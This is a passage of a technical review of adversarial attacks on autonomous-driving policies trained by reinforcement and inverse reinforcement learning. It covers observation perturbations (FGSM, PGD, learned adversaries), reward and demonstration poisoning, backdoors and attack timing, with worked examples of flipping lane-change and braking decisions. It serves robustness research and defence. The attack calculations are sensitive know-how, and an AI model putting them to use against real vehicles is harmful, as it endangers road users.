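# Attacks on Driving Policies Learned by Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning

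## How learned driving policies work and where an attacker can reach them

A driving policy is a function that turns what an automated vehicle observes into a driving action, such as a steering angle, a change of speed or a decision to change lanes. Engineers can write the function as explicit rules or have a computer learn it. Two learning methods rely on a reward function, which scores how good the driving is. In reinforcement learning (RL), engineers define the reward function, and a computer uses trial and error, usually in a simulator, to find the behaviour that earns the highest total score. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the computer infers a reward function that would explain how people drove in recordings. A planner or policy then chooses actions to maximise that reward.

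An attack on a learned driving policy deliberately changes something the policy depends on so that the vehicle drives badly. The attacker may alter a camera image or the behaviour of another car while the vehicle is moving, or may tamper with the training data months earlier. *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) surveys 86 studies of RL security and traces most of the ideas back to older attacks on classifiers, only some of which have been tried on RL.

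### One left turn, from sensors to steering

A car without a green arrow is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. A van is 45 metres away and approaching at 12 metres per second, so it will arrive in a little under four seconds. The car can turn now or wait.

Demontis and colleagues divide the system that makes that choice into perception, planning and control. Perception turns camera images, radar returns and distance measurements from lidar (a laser scanner) into a description of the scene: the van, its speed, the kerb, a pedestrian about to cross the side street. Planning works at several scales. Route planning picked this junction some minutes ago, behavioural planning chooses between going and waiting, and motion planning sets the path through the junction and the speed along it. Control converts the path and speed into steering, throttle and braking.

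A learned policy may choose only the manoeuvre, picking one of a handful of options for ordinary code to carry out. It may also work at a lower level, setting acceleration or steering many times a second. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes one system that steers with a Q-network, a neural network that estimates the future reward of each available action, and another that plans paths with IRL. Or the policy may replace most of the chain. DAVE-2, an early end-to-end system trained to copy human steering, took an image from a front camera and returned a steering angle. Newer end-to-end models usually return a trajectory, a series of points for the car to pass through over the next few seconds, and a conventional controller follows it.

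A policy's place in the driving system affects how it fails. If its only outputs are "go" and "wait", a disturbance either has no effect or reverses the decision. A policy that sets the steering angle can be wrong by a little or a lot, and the error changes what the camera records next. If a policy receives a list of positions and speeds instead of images, an attacker who manipulates images must first make the perception software report a false object. An end-to-end model lacks this barrier, and Demontis and colleagues point out that an attacker can then disturb planning and control through perception without targeting the RL component.

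### Rewards, returns and the Q-learning update

RL treats the drive as a Markov decision process, a sequence of steps in which the next situation depends only on the present one and on the action taken. The state $s$ is everything about the junction that matters, including what the van's driver intends. The observation $o$ is the part of it that reaches the policy, with sensor errors and blind spots. The action $a$ is what the policy chooses, and the reward $r$ is the score for that step. Training aims at the discounted return, the sum of all rewards from now on with later ones counting for less:

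$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1.

A planner from the robotaxi developer Motional, described in *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025), illustrates these quantities. Its state consists of the position, speed and acceleration of the car and of the vehicle ahead, plus the speed limit and the next point where the car must stop. Every half second the planner picks one of five values of jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. With $\gamma = 0.99$ per step, a reward eight seconds away has about 85% of its original weight. The reward consists mostly of penalties. Up to a common scale factor, the penalty for a step in collision with the vehicle ahead is 10 times the square of the closing speed, and the penalty for a step below the speed limit is 0.1 times the shortfall. If the closing speed and the shortfall are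 both 5 metres per second, these penalties are 250 and 0.5, so one step in collision is penalized as much as 500 steps, or more than four minutes, of driving below the limit. Engineers chose these weights by hand, and anyone able to change them before training would change which risks the finished policy takes.

Q-learning, one of the oldest RL algorithms, keeps an estimate $Q(o,a)$ of the return that follows if the vehicle takes action $a$ after observation $o$ and acts as well as it can from then on. After every step it corrects the estimate:

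$$Q(o_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(o_t,a_t) + \alpha \left[ r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(o_{t+1},a') - Q(o_t,a_t) \right]$$

The first two terms in the bracket, the reward just received and the best estimated future return, add up to a new estimate. The third term is the old estimate, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far it moves towards the new one. Suppose the estimate for "go" in front of the van is 3, and the car goes and crashes. The crash gives a reward of −8 and ends the episode, so there is no future return to add. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the estimate falls to 3 + 0.1 × (−8 − 3) = 1.9. If the estimate for "wait" is 2.0, the car will wait next time.

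The controller will wait, because waiting leads by 0.1 and the controller takes the action with the highest estimate, however small the lead. A real junction produces far too many different observations for a table of estimates, so a Q-network computes them, and training adjusts its weights to shrink the bracketed term. Because each estimate depends on the estimate for the following step, training carries the effect of a false reward back to the situations that lead to it.

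Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly instead of comparing action values. The network outputs a probability for each action, or a mean and a spread for a steering angle, and training makes an action more probable when a high return followed it. This suits steering and acceleration, which can take any value within a range. Because returns vary widely between episodes, actor-critic methods train a second network, the critic, to estimate the expected return from each situation. They then make the policy (the actor) more likely to repeat an action only when the return exceeds that estimate. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used actor-critic method, also limits how much one update can change the policy. PPO learns from driving by the current policy, while a Q-network can also learn from stored experience that older versions collected. Corrupted experience can therefore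 remain in a Q-network's store and affect later training.

### Copying drivers and inferring what they want

The most direct way to learn from people is behaviour cloning. The training algorithm compares the network's output for a recorded observation with what the human driver did, then adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. This is ordinary supervised learning, and its known weakness in driving is that small errors can grow. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a slight deviation from the lane centre that increases until the car leaves the road. The recordings contain few examples of recovery because good drivers seldom need to recover. The measure of error is also crude, since two trajectories can be equally close to the human one even when only one of them brakes hard.

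IRL infers the preferences behind the same recordings. If drivers turning left consistently wait when a van is four seconds away and go when it is seven seconds away, a reward function that weighs risk against delay in a certain ratio would account for it. A planner that maximises this reward can then act at junctions that appear in no recording. However, many reward functions can account for the same driving, and *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) traces this problem through the field from its early work. An attacker who supplies bad demonstrations to a cloned policy teaches it the wrong response to particular situations and others like them, whereas the same demonstrations given to IRL shift the inferred preferences, which apply everywhere.

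Many developers now train a policy by imitation first and then by RL. *Apollo World* (2026) describes a model trained on hundreds of millions of frames of recorded traffic and then fine-tuned by RL. Fine-tuning reduced the collision rate on the paper's standard evaluation set from 1.51% to 0.60%, while the average distance from the recorded trajectories rose slightly, from 0.74 to 0.78 metres.

### What runs on public roads

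Evidence that such policies drive real vehicles has grown quickly since 2025, but it is very uneven in detail.

Motional has published the fullest account for IRL. In the planner of Tomov and colleagues, a tree search simulates many sequences of jerk commands and proposes 100 candidate trajectories. A scoring network, trained by IRL on 1,360 hours of expert driving, then picks the most human-like. The planner controls only speed, along a fixed path. It drove 268 miles in and around Las Vegas with a safety driver aboard. The driver took over for safety about once every 18 miles, but never because the car had mishandled a vehicle ahead or one cutting in. DriveIRL, Motional's earlier planner with the same kind of scorer, needed a safety takeover every 1.4 miles in the same trials. The team also trained an RL policy with PPO to guide the search but did not use it in the car. The policy was overly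 cautious, and simulating ahead with it took more than half a second per decision, when the limit was a tenth of a second. In 2018, Baidu's engineers had taken a related approach, using IRL to tune the reward function of the planner in Apollo, the company's driving platform, and testing the result on public roads.

NVIDIA uses RL to refine a model that already drives. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a network that takes images from two front cameras, writes a short explanation of what the car should do, and outputs a trajectory of about six seconds. After imitation training, the RL stage samples several outputs for the same scene and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Another AI model grades the explanation, a set of rules checks that the motion matches it, and a third reward penalizes collisions, jerk and distance from the human driver's trajectory. With all three, the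 share of test cases with a close encounter fell from 6.9% to 3.7%. With only the grade for explanations, the explanations improved, but their match with the motion fell from 0.62 to 0.53. The incomplete reward caused this mismatch without any attack. NVIDIA reports that a test vehicle handled city streets without human intervention, but gives no mileage and does not state whether the vehicle used the version refined by RL.

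According to *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the driverless taxi company Waymo trains its driving model by RL in a simulator, with a learned "Critic" to judge the driving. A separate onboard layer checks each trajectory before the car follows it. This layer also uses RL techniques, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), so the learned driver may not be checked by fixed rules alone. Waymo describes the limits the layer enforces as hard constraints from physics and traffic law. The company doesn't name an algorithm or a reward function in either post.

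Tesla discloses even less. Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.11* (2026), a third-party copy of Tesla's June release notes, lists an upgrade to the RL stage of training for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the system in customers' cars that requires an attentive driver. The entry indicates that Tesla uses RL to train a mass-market product, but it omits the reward, the algorithm and how much of the system's behaviour comes from RL.

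Smaller projects give RL a larger role. *DriveZero* (2026) describes a policy called DriveRL that drove a small fleet on a crowded urban road. It learned without human demonstrations, through self-play, in which one policy controls many of the vehicles in a simulation at once. Recorded drives supplied only the starting scenes and the goals. On the car, the policy receives detected vehicles, a local map and goal points, so it still relies on conventional perception. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning for Path Planning in Constrained Parking Scenarios* (2026) describes a narrower application, a parking planner that ran on a real vehicle and turned a target position and a set of obstacles into a path. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) comes from a team in Estonia whose longer-term goal is deployment in the city of Tartu.

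This evidence suggests that RL helps shape vehicles now in service. But nobody outside Waymo or Tesla can say how much of their cars' behavior at an unprotected left turn comes from RL and how much comes from imitation or written rules. That limits how far a result measured on a research policy can be applied to those cars.

### Five points of entry

An attacker can reach a learned policy through its inputs on the road or through the material of its training.

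| Point of entry | When | What the attacker changes | At the left turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | While driving | Pixels or numbers on their way to the policy | The van appears at 60 metres when it is at 45 |
| Physical scene | While driving | Objects, markings or light that the sensors record | A printed pattern beside the junction disturbs the camera image |
| Other road users | While driving | The movements of a car or pedestrian | An oncoming car slows as if to yield, then speeds up |
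| Training reward | Before deployment | The score for some steps of simulated driving | Cutting in front of oncoming cars earns points |
| Demonstrations | Before deployment | The recordings that training copies or interprets | Recorded drivers accept gaps that are too short |

The boundaries between the rows are not always clear. Deng and colleagues describe an experiment in which a projector throws a fake traffic sign in front of a camera, which changes the scene, while a device that sends false echoes to a lidar changes the observation without putting any object on the road. In practice, the rows differ in the access an attacker needs. Altering numbers inside the car requires breaking into its software or internal network, and an attacker who manages that may have simpler ways to cause harm. Demontis and colleagues also list attackers who overwrite the policy's commands on their way to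 the actuators or alter the training code. A printed pattern or an oddly driven car requires no break-in, but gives the attacker far less control over what reaches the policy.

An attacker may be able to influence a driving policy's training data by driving a car in the fleet that supplies it. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving While Deployed*, updated an end-to-end model on production vehicles in three Chinese cities with 11,162 recordings of moments when a human took over. Their method is supervised learning with a learned scorer, not RL, but it shows how a driver's actions can reach the training data. When someone intervenes, the car saves the 30 seconds before and after, and the recording helps to shape the next version. The update raised the success rate in reconstructed scenes from 70.87% to 81.60%. Ren and colleagues designed the scorer to account for the fact that drivers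 often intervene late or needlessly. The filters they mention remove recordings with missing sensor data or broken trajectories. A deliberately misleading takeover with complete data and a smooth trajectory would pass both filters, although whether enough of them could shift the model is an open question.

RL can also depend on demonstrations. One of the rewards in *Alpamayo-R1* includes the distance from the human driver's trajectory, so false recordings of human driving would corrupt that reward too. *DriveZero* uses no demonstrations, but it therefore relies entirely on the reward and the simulator.

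The survey by Demontis and colleagues sorts attackers' aims by the kind of security they violate. An attack on integrity makes a working policy act wrongly or plants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. An attack on availability spoils training so that the policy never learns its task. An attack on privacy copies the policy by watching it act, and the survey found only one study of that. Most attacks on finished policies try to make the return as small as possible; fewer steer the policy to a state the attacker has chosen. In driving, a low return can mean that the car crashes or that it sits at the junction and never turns, and these outcomes can be distinguished by their collision rates.

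### Knowledge of the victim, and two standard formulas

A white-box attacker knows the policy's internal parameters, a black-box attacker can only observe its inputs and outputs, and grey-box cases lie in between. An attacker without the parameters usually trains a surrogate model to imitate the victim and attacks the surrogate, hoping the same change will fool both. Demontis and colleagues call the white-box setting unrealistic but useful for worst-case testing, since it gives an upper bound on the damage. However, only a perfect white-box attacker would establish that bound. An actual attack finds one harmful change, which may not be the most harmful, so a policy that survives it may still fail against another.

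White-box attacks on the observation mostly build on two formulas, both devised for image classifiers. Let $x$ be the input, $\theta$ the network's parameters and $L(\theta, x, y)$ a loss that is small when the network's output agrees with $y$. For a policy, $y$ is usually the action it would have taken undisturbed. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) makes a single step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

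The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each input value, the direction in which the loss rises. FGSM moves every value by the full perturbation budget $\epsilon$ in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size $\eta$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_\epsilon \Big( x^{k} + \eta \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{k}, y)\big) \Big)$$

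PGD starts from $x^0 = x$ or from a random point nearby. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ clips each value to within $\epsilon$ of the original. PGD usually finds more damaging inputs than FGSM for the same $\epsilon$, because FGSM uses only the gradient at $x$, which approximates the network well only close to $x$.

Changes too small to notice can work because their effects add up. The FGSM step raises the loss by approximately $\epsilon$ times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. An image of 84 by 84 pixels has 7,056 values, so if each has a gradient of 0.01 and $\epsilon$ is 0.01, the loss rises by about 0.7. With the same gradients, a list of 20 positions and speeds would give a rise of only 0.002. List-based policies can still be vulnerable, because each number in a short list carries far more meaning than a pixel and can have a much larger gradient. Budgets are also not comparable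 across the two kinds of input. An $\epsilon$ of 0.01 is invisible in a picture, but in a list it may stand for a centimetre or several metres, depending on how the designers scaled the numbers.

Driving also limits how long an attacker has to compute a change. Tomov and colleagues wanted their planner to run at least ten times a second, so an attacker who computes a new change for each decision has less than a tenth of a second each time. One team in the survey by Demontis and colleagues concluded that a practical attack cannot wait for the current observation, and computed in advance a single change that works on many observations.

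## Small changes to the observation that change the action

An attacker can change a Q-network's choice just by altering the input until a different action has the highest value. Basic calculus shows how large the alteration must be.

### The gap between the two best actions

Consider a car on a motorway that is catching up with a slower one. Its Q-network receives six numbers, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and ranks "stay in lane" first and "change to the left lane" second. The gap between the two values is

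$$g(x) = Q(x,\text{stay}) - Q(x,\text{change})$$

While $g$ is positive the car stays in its lane, so the attacker has to push $g$ below zero. The derivative $\partial g/\partial x_i$ is the rate at which the gap grows when input $i$ rises and the others stay put. For a small change $\delta$ to the whole input,

$$g(x+\delta) \approx g(x) + \sum_i \frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i}\,\delta_i$$

Each input contributes its own term to the sum, so the attacker can treat them one at a time. An input with a positive derivative should go down by the full perturbation budget $\epsilon$, and one with a negative derivative should go up by $\epsilon$. Either way the input takes $\epsilon\,|\partial g/\partial x_i|$ off the gap. The choice flips once these reductions add up to more than the gap, which gives the smallest sufficient budget to first order:

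$$\epsilon_{\min} \approx \frac{g(x)}{\sum_i |\partial g/\partial x_i|}$$

Suppose the gap is 0.08 and the gradient is (0.5, −0.8, 0.3, 0.2, −0.1, 0.1). The absolute values add up to 2.0, so the budget is 0.08 / 2.0 = 0.04.

| Input | Derivative of the gap | Attacker's change | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the car ahead | 0.5 | −0.04 | −0.020 |
| Closing speed on the car ahead | −0.8 | +0.04 | −0.032 |
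| Closing speed of the car behind in the left lane | 0.3 | −0.04 | −0.012 |
| Own speed | 0.2 | −0.04 | −0.008 |
| Distance to the car behind in the left lane | −0.1 | +0.04 | −0.004 |
| Position within the lane | 0.1 | −0.04 | −0.004 |

At a budget of 0.04 the two actions tie, and above that the car moves into the left lane. With the same gradient, closing a gap of 0.6 between the actions would take a budget of 0.3, almost a third of each input's range.

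The figure of 0.04 is probably close, but 0.3 could be far off, because the gradient is a good guide only near the original input. A tester can check either figure by giving the network the altered input and seeing which action it chooses. If the action stays the same, another change of the same size might still flip it. Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that finding the exact range of a network's outputs over a range of inputs is NP-complete, which rules it out for real-time use in many robots. Instead, they pass the upper and lower limits of each input through the network layer by layer, which takes less computation but gives more cautious bounds. These bounds can prove that no change within a budget flips the action, while a successful attack proves that some change does. The first-order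 rule proves neither, but it needs only one gradient computation and helps a tester choose which changes to try.

With more than two actions, the action with the second-highest score may not be the easiest one to make the policy choose. If "brake" scores 0.12 below "stay" but the absolute gradients of that gap add up to 4, a budget of 0.03 is enough to make the car brake. The tester has to divide the gap by the sum of its absolute gradients for every alternative action and keep the smallest result.

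An easy flip may also do little damage. The gap is the network's estimate of the return the car loses by taking the other action once and driving undisturbed afterwards. If that estimate is right, flipping a choice with a gap of 0.08 reduces the return by 0.08, whereas the crash in the left-turn example reduced it by 8. The attacker can do serious harm in a single step only if the gap is large and the gradients are steep, or if the network's estimates are wrong. Otherwise the attacker has to continue the attack for several steps, and the assumption of undisturbed driving no longer holds. A list of the smallest budgets along a test drive is therefore hard to interpret unless it also gives the gaps.

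### Steering and acceleration

A policy that outputs a steering angle or an acceleration has no threshold to cross. Let $u(x)$ be the acceleration it chooses. To first order, a budget of $\epsilon$ can shift it by up to

$$|\Delta u| \approx \epsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial u}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

If the absolute gradients again add up to 2.0, now in metres per second squared per unit of input, a budget of 0.04 shifts the acceleration by 0.08 and a budget of 0.01 shifts it by 0.02. Every budget has some effect, so testers have to define a successful attack by its consequence, such as leaving the lane or coming within a certain distance of another car. Small errors can have such consequences if they last. An acceleration that is wrong by 0.5 metres per second squared for four seconds leaves the car 4 metres from where it should be, with its speed wrong by 2 metres per second.

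One way to attack such a policy is to look for the altered input $x'$ that moves the action furthest. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, call this the maximal action difference attack. For a policy with mean action $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how much its actions vary at random, the attack maximises

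$$\big(\mu(x)-\mu(x')\big)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\big(\mu(x)-\mu(x')\big)$$

The $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives more weight to a shift in an action that normally varies little. Plain gradient ascent can't start from $x$, because the difference and its gradient are both zero there, so the search adds random noise to its steps.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that the return lost to the worst attack is at most a constant times the largest shift in the policy's action probabilities, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The constant is $2\,[1+\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2]$ times the largest reward for one step. With a typical discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, the constant is about 19,800 times the largest reward, but two returns can never differ by more than 200 times that reward. The bound is therefore informative only if the probabilities shift by about 1% or less. A Q-network always takes its top action, so the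 shift is either 0 or 1, and the bound is uninformative if an attack can change even one choice. Luu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Perturbed States for Transformed Input-robust Reinforcement Learning*, derive a version for continuous control that depends on the distance between the original and altered inputs, and base a defence on it. Such bounds are a good reason to keep a policy's output steady, but they don't predict how badly a car will drive.

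### Pixels, metres and flags

An image gives the attacker far more values to change than a short list of numbers does. Q-networks that learn from video often take four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 values between 0 and 1. If the average absolute gradient is 0.01, the absolute gradients sum to about 282, and a budget of about 0.002 closes a gap of 0.6. That budget is roughly half of one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. Closing the same gap took a budget of 0.3 for the motorway car, whose observation is a list of six numbers.

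Random noise is much less effective than an attack, especially when the input has many values. If every value moves up or down by $\epsilon$ at random, most of the effects cancel, and the typical change in the gap is $\epsilon$ times the square root of the sum of the squared gradients. For the image, with equal gradients of 0.01, the typical change is 1.7$\epsilon$, compared with 282$\epsilon$ for the attack. For the list, it is 1.02$\epsilon$, compared with 2.0$\epsilon$. An image-based policy can therefore drive well through heavy camera noise and still fail under an attack a hundred times smaller. With a short list, if a small attack flips the choice, ordinary sensor error of about the same size will probably flip it sometimes too.

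Even within one list, the same budget can mean very different things, because the list may mix what Everett and colleagues give as examples: positions, angles and torques. Suppose the budget is 0.3 and the designers have not rescaled the inputs:

- For a distance in metres, 0.3 is 30 centimetres, which hardly matters between cars on a motorway.
- For a heading in radians, 0.3 is 17 degrees. A car travelling at 20 metres per second at that angle to its lane moves sideways at almost 6 metres per second.
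- For a flag that is 1 if there is a lane to the left and 0 if there isn't, 0.3 is meaningless. The software upstream produces only 0 or 1, so an attacker who works through it must either flip the flag completely or leave it alone.

Everett and colleagues therefore give each input its own limit $\epsilon_i$, which is zero for anything the attacker can't alter. The choice then flips, to first order, when

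$$\sum_i \epsilon_i \left|\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i}\right| > g(x)$$

In the motorway example, an attacker who can alter only the closing speed on the car ahead must change that input by 0.08 / 0.8 = 0.1. If 1 on its scale stands for 30 metres per second, that is an error of 3 metres per second, which an engineer can compare with the known error of the radar. An $\epsilon$ given without physical units can't be compared this way. In the robot simulations of Zhang and colleagues, the budget applies to normalised inputs, so the same value, such as 0.075, can stand for a different physical amount for each input.

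A short list of inputs also helps an attacker who can't compute gradients. The attacker can estimate the gradient by nudging each input up and then down and recording how the output changes, which takes two queries per input. That is 12 queries for the list of six, but 56,448 for the stack of video frames. Zhang, Azad and colleagues (2023) attacked lane-changing policies without gradient information in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Lane Changing Algorithms*, including a Q-network that picked from a set of manoeuvres and a policy that produced continuous actions. Their attacker needs access to the vehicle's sensor values and has to keep the changes small enough to escape detection.

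### The true state and the altered one

An attack on the observation leaves the road as it was. If the policy at the left turn receives a van at 60 metres, the real van is still at 45 metres and arrives when it would have arrived anyway. Zhang and colleagues formalised this situation in 2020 as the state-adversarial Markov decision process, and most later work on these attacks builds on it. It has the usual states, actions, rewards, transition probabilities and discount factor, plus a set $B(s)$ for every state $s$. The set contains the false states that the attacker may present when the truth is $s$. Each step of driving then runs as follows:

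1. The world is in state $s$.
2. The attacker picks a false state $\hat{s}$ from $B(s)$.
3. The policy chooses an action $a$ with probability $\pi(a \mid \hat{s})$.
4. The world moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$ and pays the reward $R(s,a,s')$.

The false state matters only in the third step, since everything that happens on the road depends on the true state. In the paper's example, a car plans its route from satellite positioning and hits a wall because the position is slightly wrong. This can happen without an attacker, and the same framework covers ordinary sensor error if one assumes that the error is always the worst possible.

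Testing software must check for collisions in the true state, because a checker that received the same false distances as the policy could record a crash as a safe pass. *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (2022) trained highway-driving policies against perturbation budgets of 1/255 to 3/255 and always used the true state to detect collisions and other safety violations.

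For a fixed policy, the expected return under the most damaging attacker satisfies

$$V(s) = \min_{\hat{s}\in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

The attacker chooses the false state that minimizes the sum of immediate and future rewards. The equation has the same form as the one used in Q-learning, except that it takes a minimum over false states instead of a maximum over actions.

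Choosing a good policy for such a world is harder than in ordinary RL. Zhang and colleagues prove that there may be no single policy that is best in every state, so improving the return from one state may lower it from another. They also construct a three-state example in which the attacker can make the normally optimal policy choose the wrong action every time, so its return is zero. A policy that acts at random does better there because false observations don't affect its actions.

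### Why the worst attack has to be learned

Once the policy's parameters are fixed, the attacker can treat it as part of the environment, like the engine or the tyres. The attacker presents a false observation, the policy reacts, the car moves, and the attacker receives the driver's reward with the sign reversed. This is an ordinary RL problem in which the attacker's actions are the false observations.

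*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses that fact to build an attack. PPO trains a second neural network to change the victim's observations in ways that lower its return, and the software clips each change to the budget before the victim acts. The attacker needs no gradients from the victim but has to run it many times, presumably in a simulator. The team tested the attack on policies that control simulated walking and running robots, and averaged the returns over 50 episodes.

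| Robot | Budget | No attack | Random noise | Most different action | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,086 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | −660 |

The return became negative for Ant and HalfCheetah because the robots moved backwards. The comparison somewhat favours the learned attack, since the table gives its best result from several settings. Even so, differences this large suggest that a policy that passes a test with random noise, or even with the maximal action difference attack, may still fail under a planned attack.

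The most different action is not necessarily the most harmful, for two reasons. The simpler is that the size of a change in the action does not measure the harm it causes. Suppose a car is braking at 3 metres per second squared as it approaches the end of a queue, and an attacker can use false observations to change this to either 8 or 1. Braking at 8 is the larger change, but it only stops the car too early, whereas braking at 1 makes the car hit the queue.

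The other reason is that an attacker can plan ahead. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) call attacks that treat each step separately "myopic". A myopic attack stops the victim from taking the best action now, whereas the strongest attack may lead the victim into a trap over several steps. They also prove that each of four common types of step-by-step attack can fail to find the most harmful attack in some cases.

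These attacks don't depend on neural networks being fragile. Zhang and colleagues solved a small grid world exactly, using a table instead of a network, so the policy had no approximation errors. It always reached its goal without interference, but when an attacker shifted the observed position by one cell, it repeatedly walked into a trap. A driving policy with perfect value estimates could fail in the same way, because two states that look nearly alike may require opposite actions. A smoother network can't solve this, but a policy that remembers earlier observations can do better. In the grid world, a policy with memory almost cancelled the attack's effect.

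Learning the attack directly becomes impractical for camera-based policies, because the attacker would have to output an entire image at every step. Sun and colleagues split the attacker into a director, which learns by RL which way to push the victim's choice of action, and an actor, which uses the victim's gradients to compute an image change that pushes it that way. The director has to learn about only a handful of possible actions, but computing the gradients requires white-box access to the victim. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) applies a similar division to driving. An attacking policy, trained with Soft Actor-Critic, selects an unsafe action for the car, and a gradient computation finds a change within $\epsilon$ that pushes the driving policy towards it. Because the attacker's objective covers the whole drive, the attacker can set up a dangerous situation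 several steps in advance.

### From Atari games to driving simulators

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) published the first study of such attacks on finished RL policies, *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*. They trained policies for four Atari games with a Q-network and two policy-gradient methods, then applied FGSM to the images the policies received. FGSM needs a loss with a useful gradient, but a Q-network's final choice of action doesn't provide one, because a tiny change to the input almost always leaves the choice unchanged. They therefore converted the Q-values into probabilities, solely to compute the attack. With two actions, the resulting step moves each input in exactly the direction that reduces the gap between the two Q-values. With more actions, it works against a weighted sum of such gaps.

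In many cases a budget of 0.001 cut the average score by half or more. The Q-networks were generally more vulnerable than the other policies. Attacks computed on a surrogate also worked, but they were less effective when the attacker knew less. A surrogate trained with the same algorithm as the victim produced more effective attacks than one trained with a different algorithm.

A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness step, so it disappears if the software saves the picture as an ordinary 8-bit image. An attacker could not deliver it through a camera and would have to alter the numbers inside the computer after their conversion to a finer scale. Zhang and colleagues later used a ten-step PGD attack that changed each pixel by at most 1/255, one full brightness step, and lowered a Q-network's score in Pong from 21, the maximum, to −21, the minimum.

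Hosseini, Houti and Qadir (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Navigation on Duckietown Platform*, attacked a policy trained with PPO to steer from camera images. They worked in the simulator for Duckietown, an open platform on which small robots follow lanes through a model town. According to Duckietown's summary, small changes to the images made the robot drive in circles, and a separate attack that falsified the rewards sent it the wrong way along the road. These results are difficult to compare with the Atari experiments because Huang and colleagues attacked policies that were already trained, whereas Hosseini and colleagues report that their attacks poisoned the learning. The circling therefore shows that corrupted images can spoil a lane-following policy, but it is weaker evidence that a well-trained policy would start circling if an attacker altered its images only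 after training.

In *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025) measured collisions in simulated highway and merging traffic. An undefended policy had a mean collision rate of 0.50 under FGSM.

The Optimism Induction Attack makes a policy overconfident by altering its observation so that a hazardous situation looks safe. Lohrasbi (2025) developed it in *Safety and Security of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Waterloo, and tested it on adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. Some attacks do the reverse and search for the observation to which the critic gives the lowest value. Zhang and colleagues had already criticised that approach because the value of a false state isn't the value of the action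 the policy will take in the true state. In cruise control, the lowest-valued observation might well be an imminent crash, and a competent policy would respond by braking.

A simple case illustrates the effect of false optimism. A car that is 20 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres per second must brake at no less than 5² / (2 × 20), or about 0.63 metres per second squared, to avoid a collision. If an attacker adds 2 metres to the reported distance and takes 1 metre per second off the reported closing speed, the same formula gives 4² / (2 × 22), or about 0.36. A policy that brakes just hard enough would then brake a little more than half as hard as it should. It would correct part of the error by braking harder later, as the reported distance shrinks along with the real one. But when the reported speeds match, the car is still closing at 1 metre per second.

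Lohrasbi found that the attack significantly impaired driving by state-of-the-art RL algorithms. The thesis is under a two-year embargo, and its public abstract doesn't report a collision rate or perturbation budget. For now, the attack is better evidence of how a cruise-control policy can fail than of how large a perturbation is needed to make it fail.

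## Why a few well-timed changes can cause a collision

A driving policy can recover from most single mistakes. Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second has to give way at a crossing lane 42 metres ahead, and can brake or accelerate at up to 7.6 metres per second squared. A false observation makes it accelerate at the maximum rate for half a second. It is then travelling at 13.8 metres per second with 36 metres left, and braking at 2.6 metres per second squared still stops it in time. If the same thing happens 12 metres from the lane, the car has 6 metres left and needs 12.5 to stop, even at maximum braking. It will enter the lane whatever the policy observes from then on, and may collide with a van if one is crossing.

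An attacker who can alter only a few observations must decide when to interfere and which action to make the driving policy take. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) treated these as separate problems, and later attacks on driving policies do the same.

### Interfering when the policy has a strong preference

Lin and colleagues' rule is to interfere when the policy strongly prefers one action to another. For a policy that outputs a probability $\pi(a \mid o)$ for each action, the strength of the preference is

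$$c(o) = \max_a \pi(a \mid o) - \min_a \pi(a \mid o)$$

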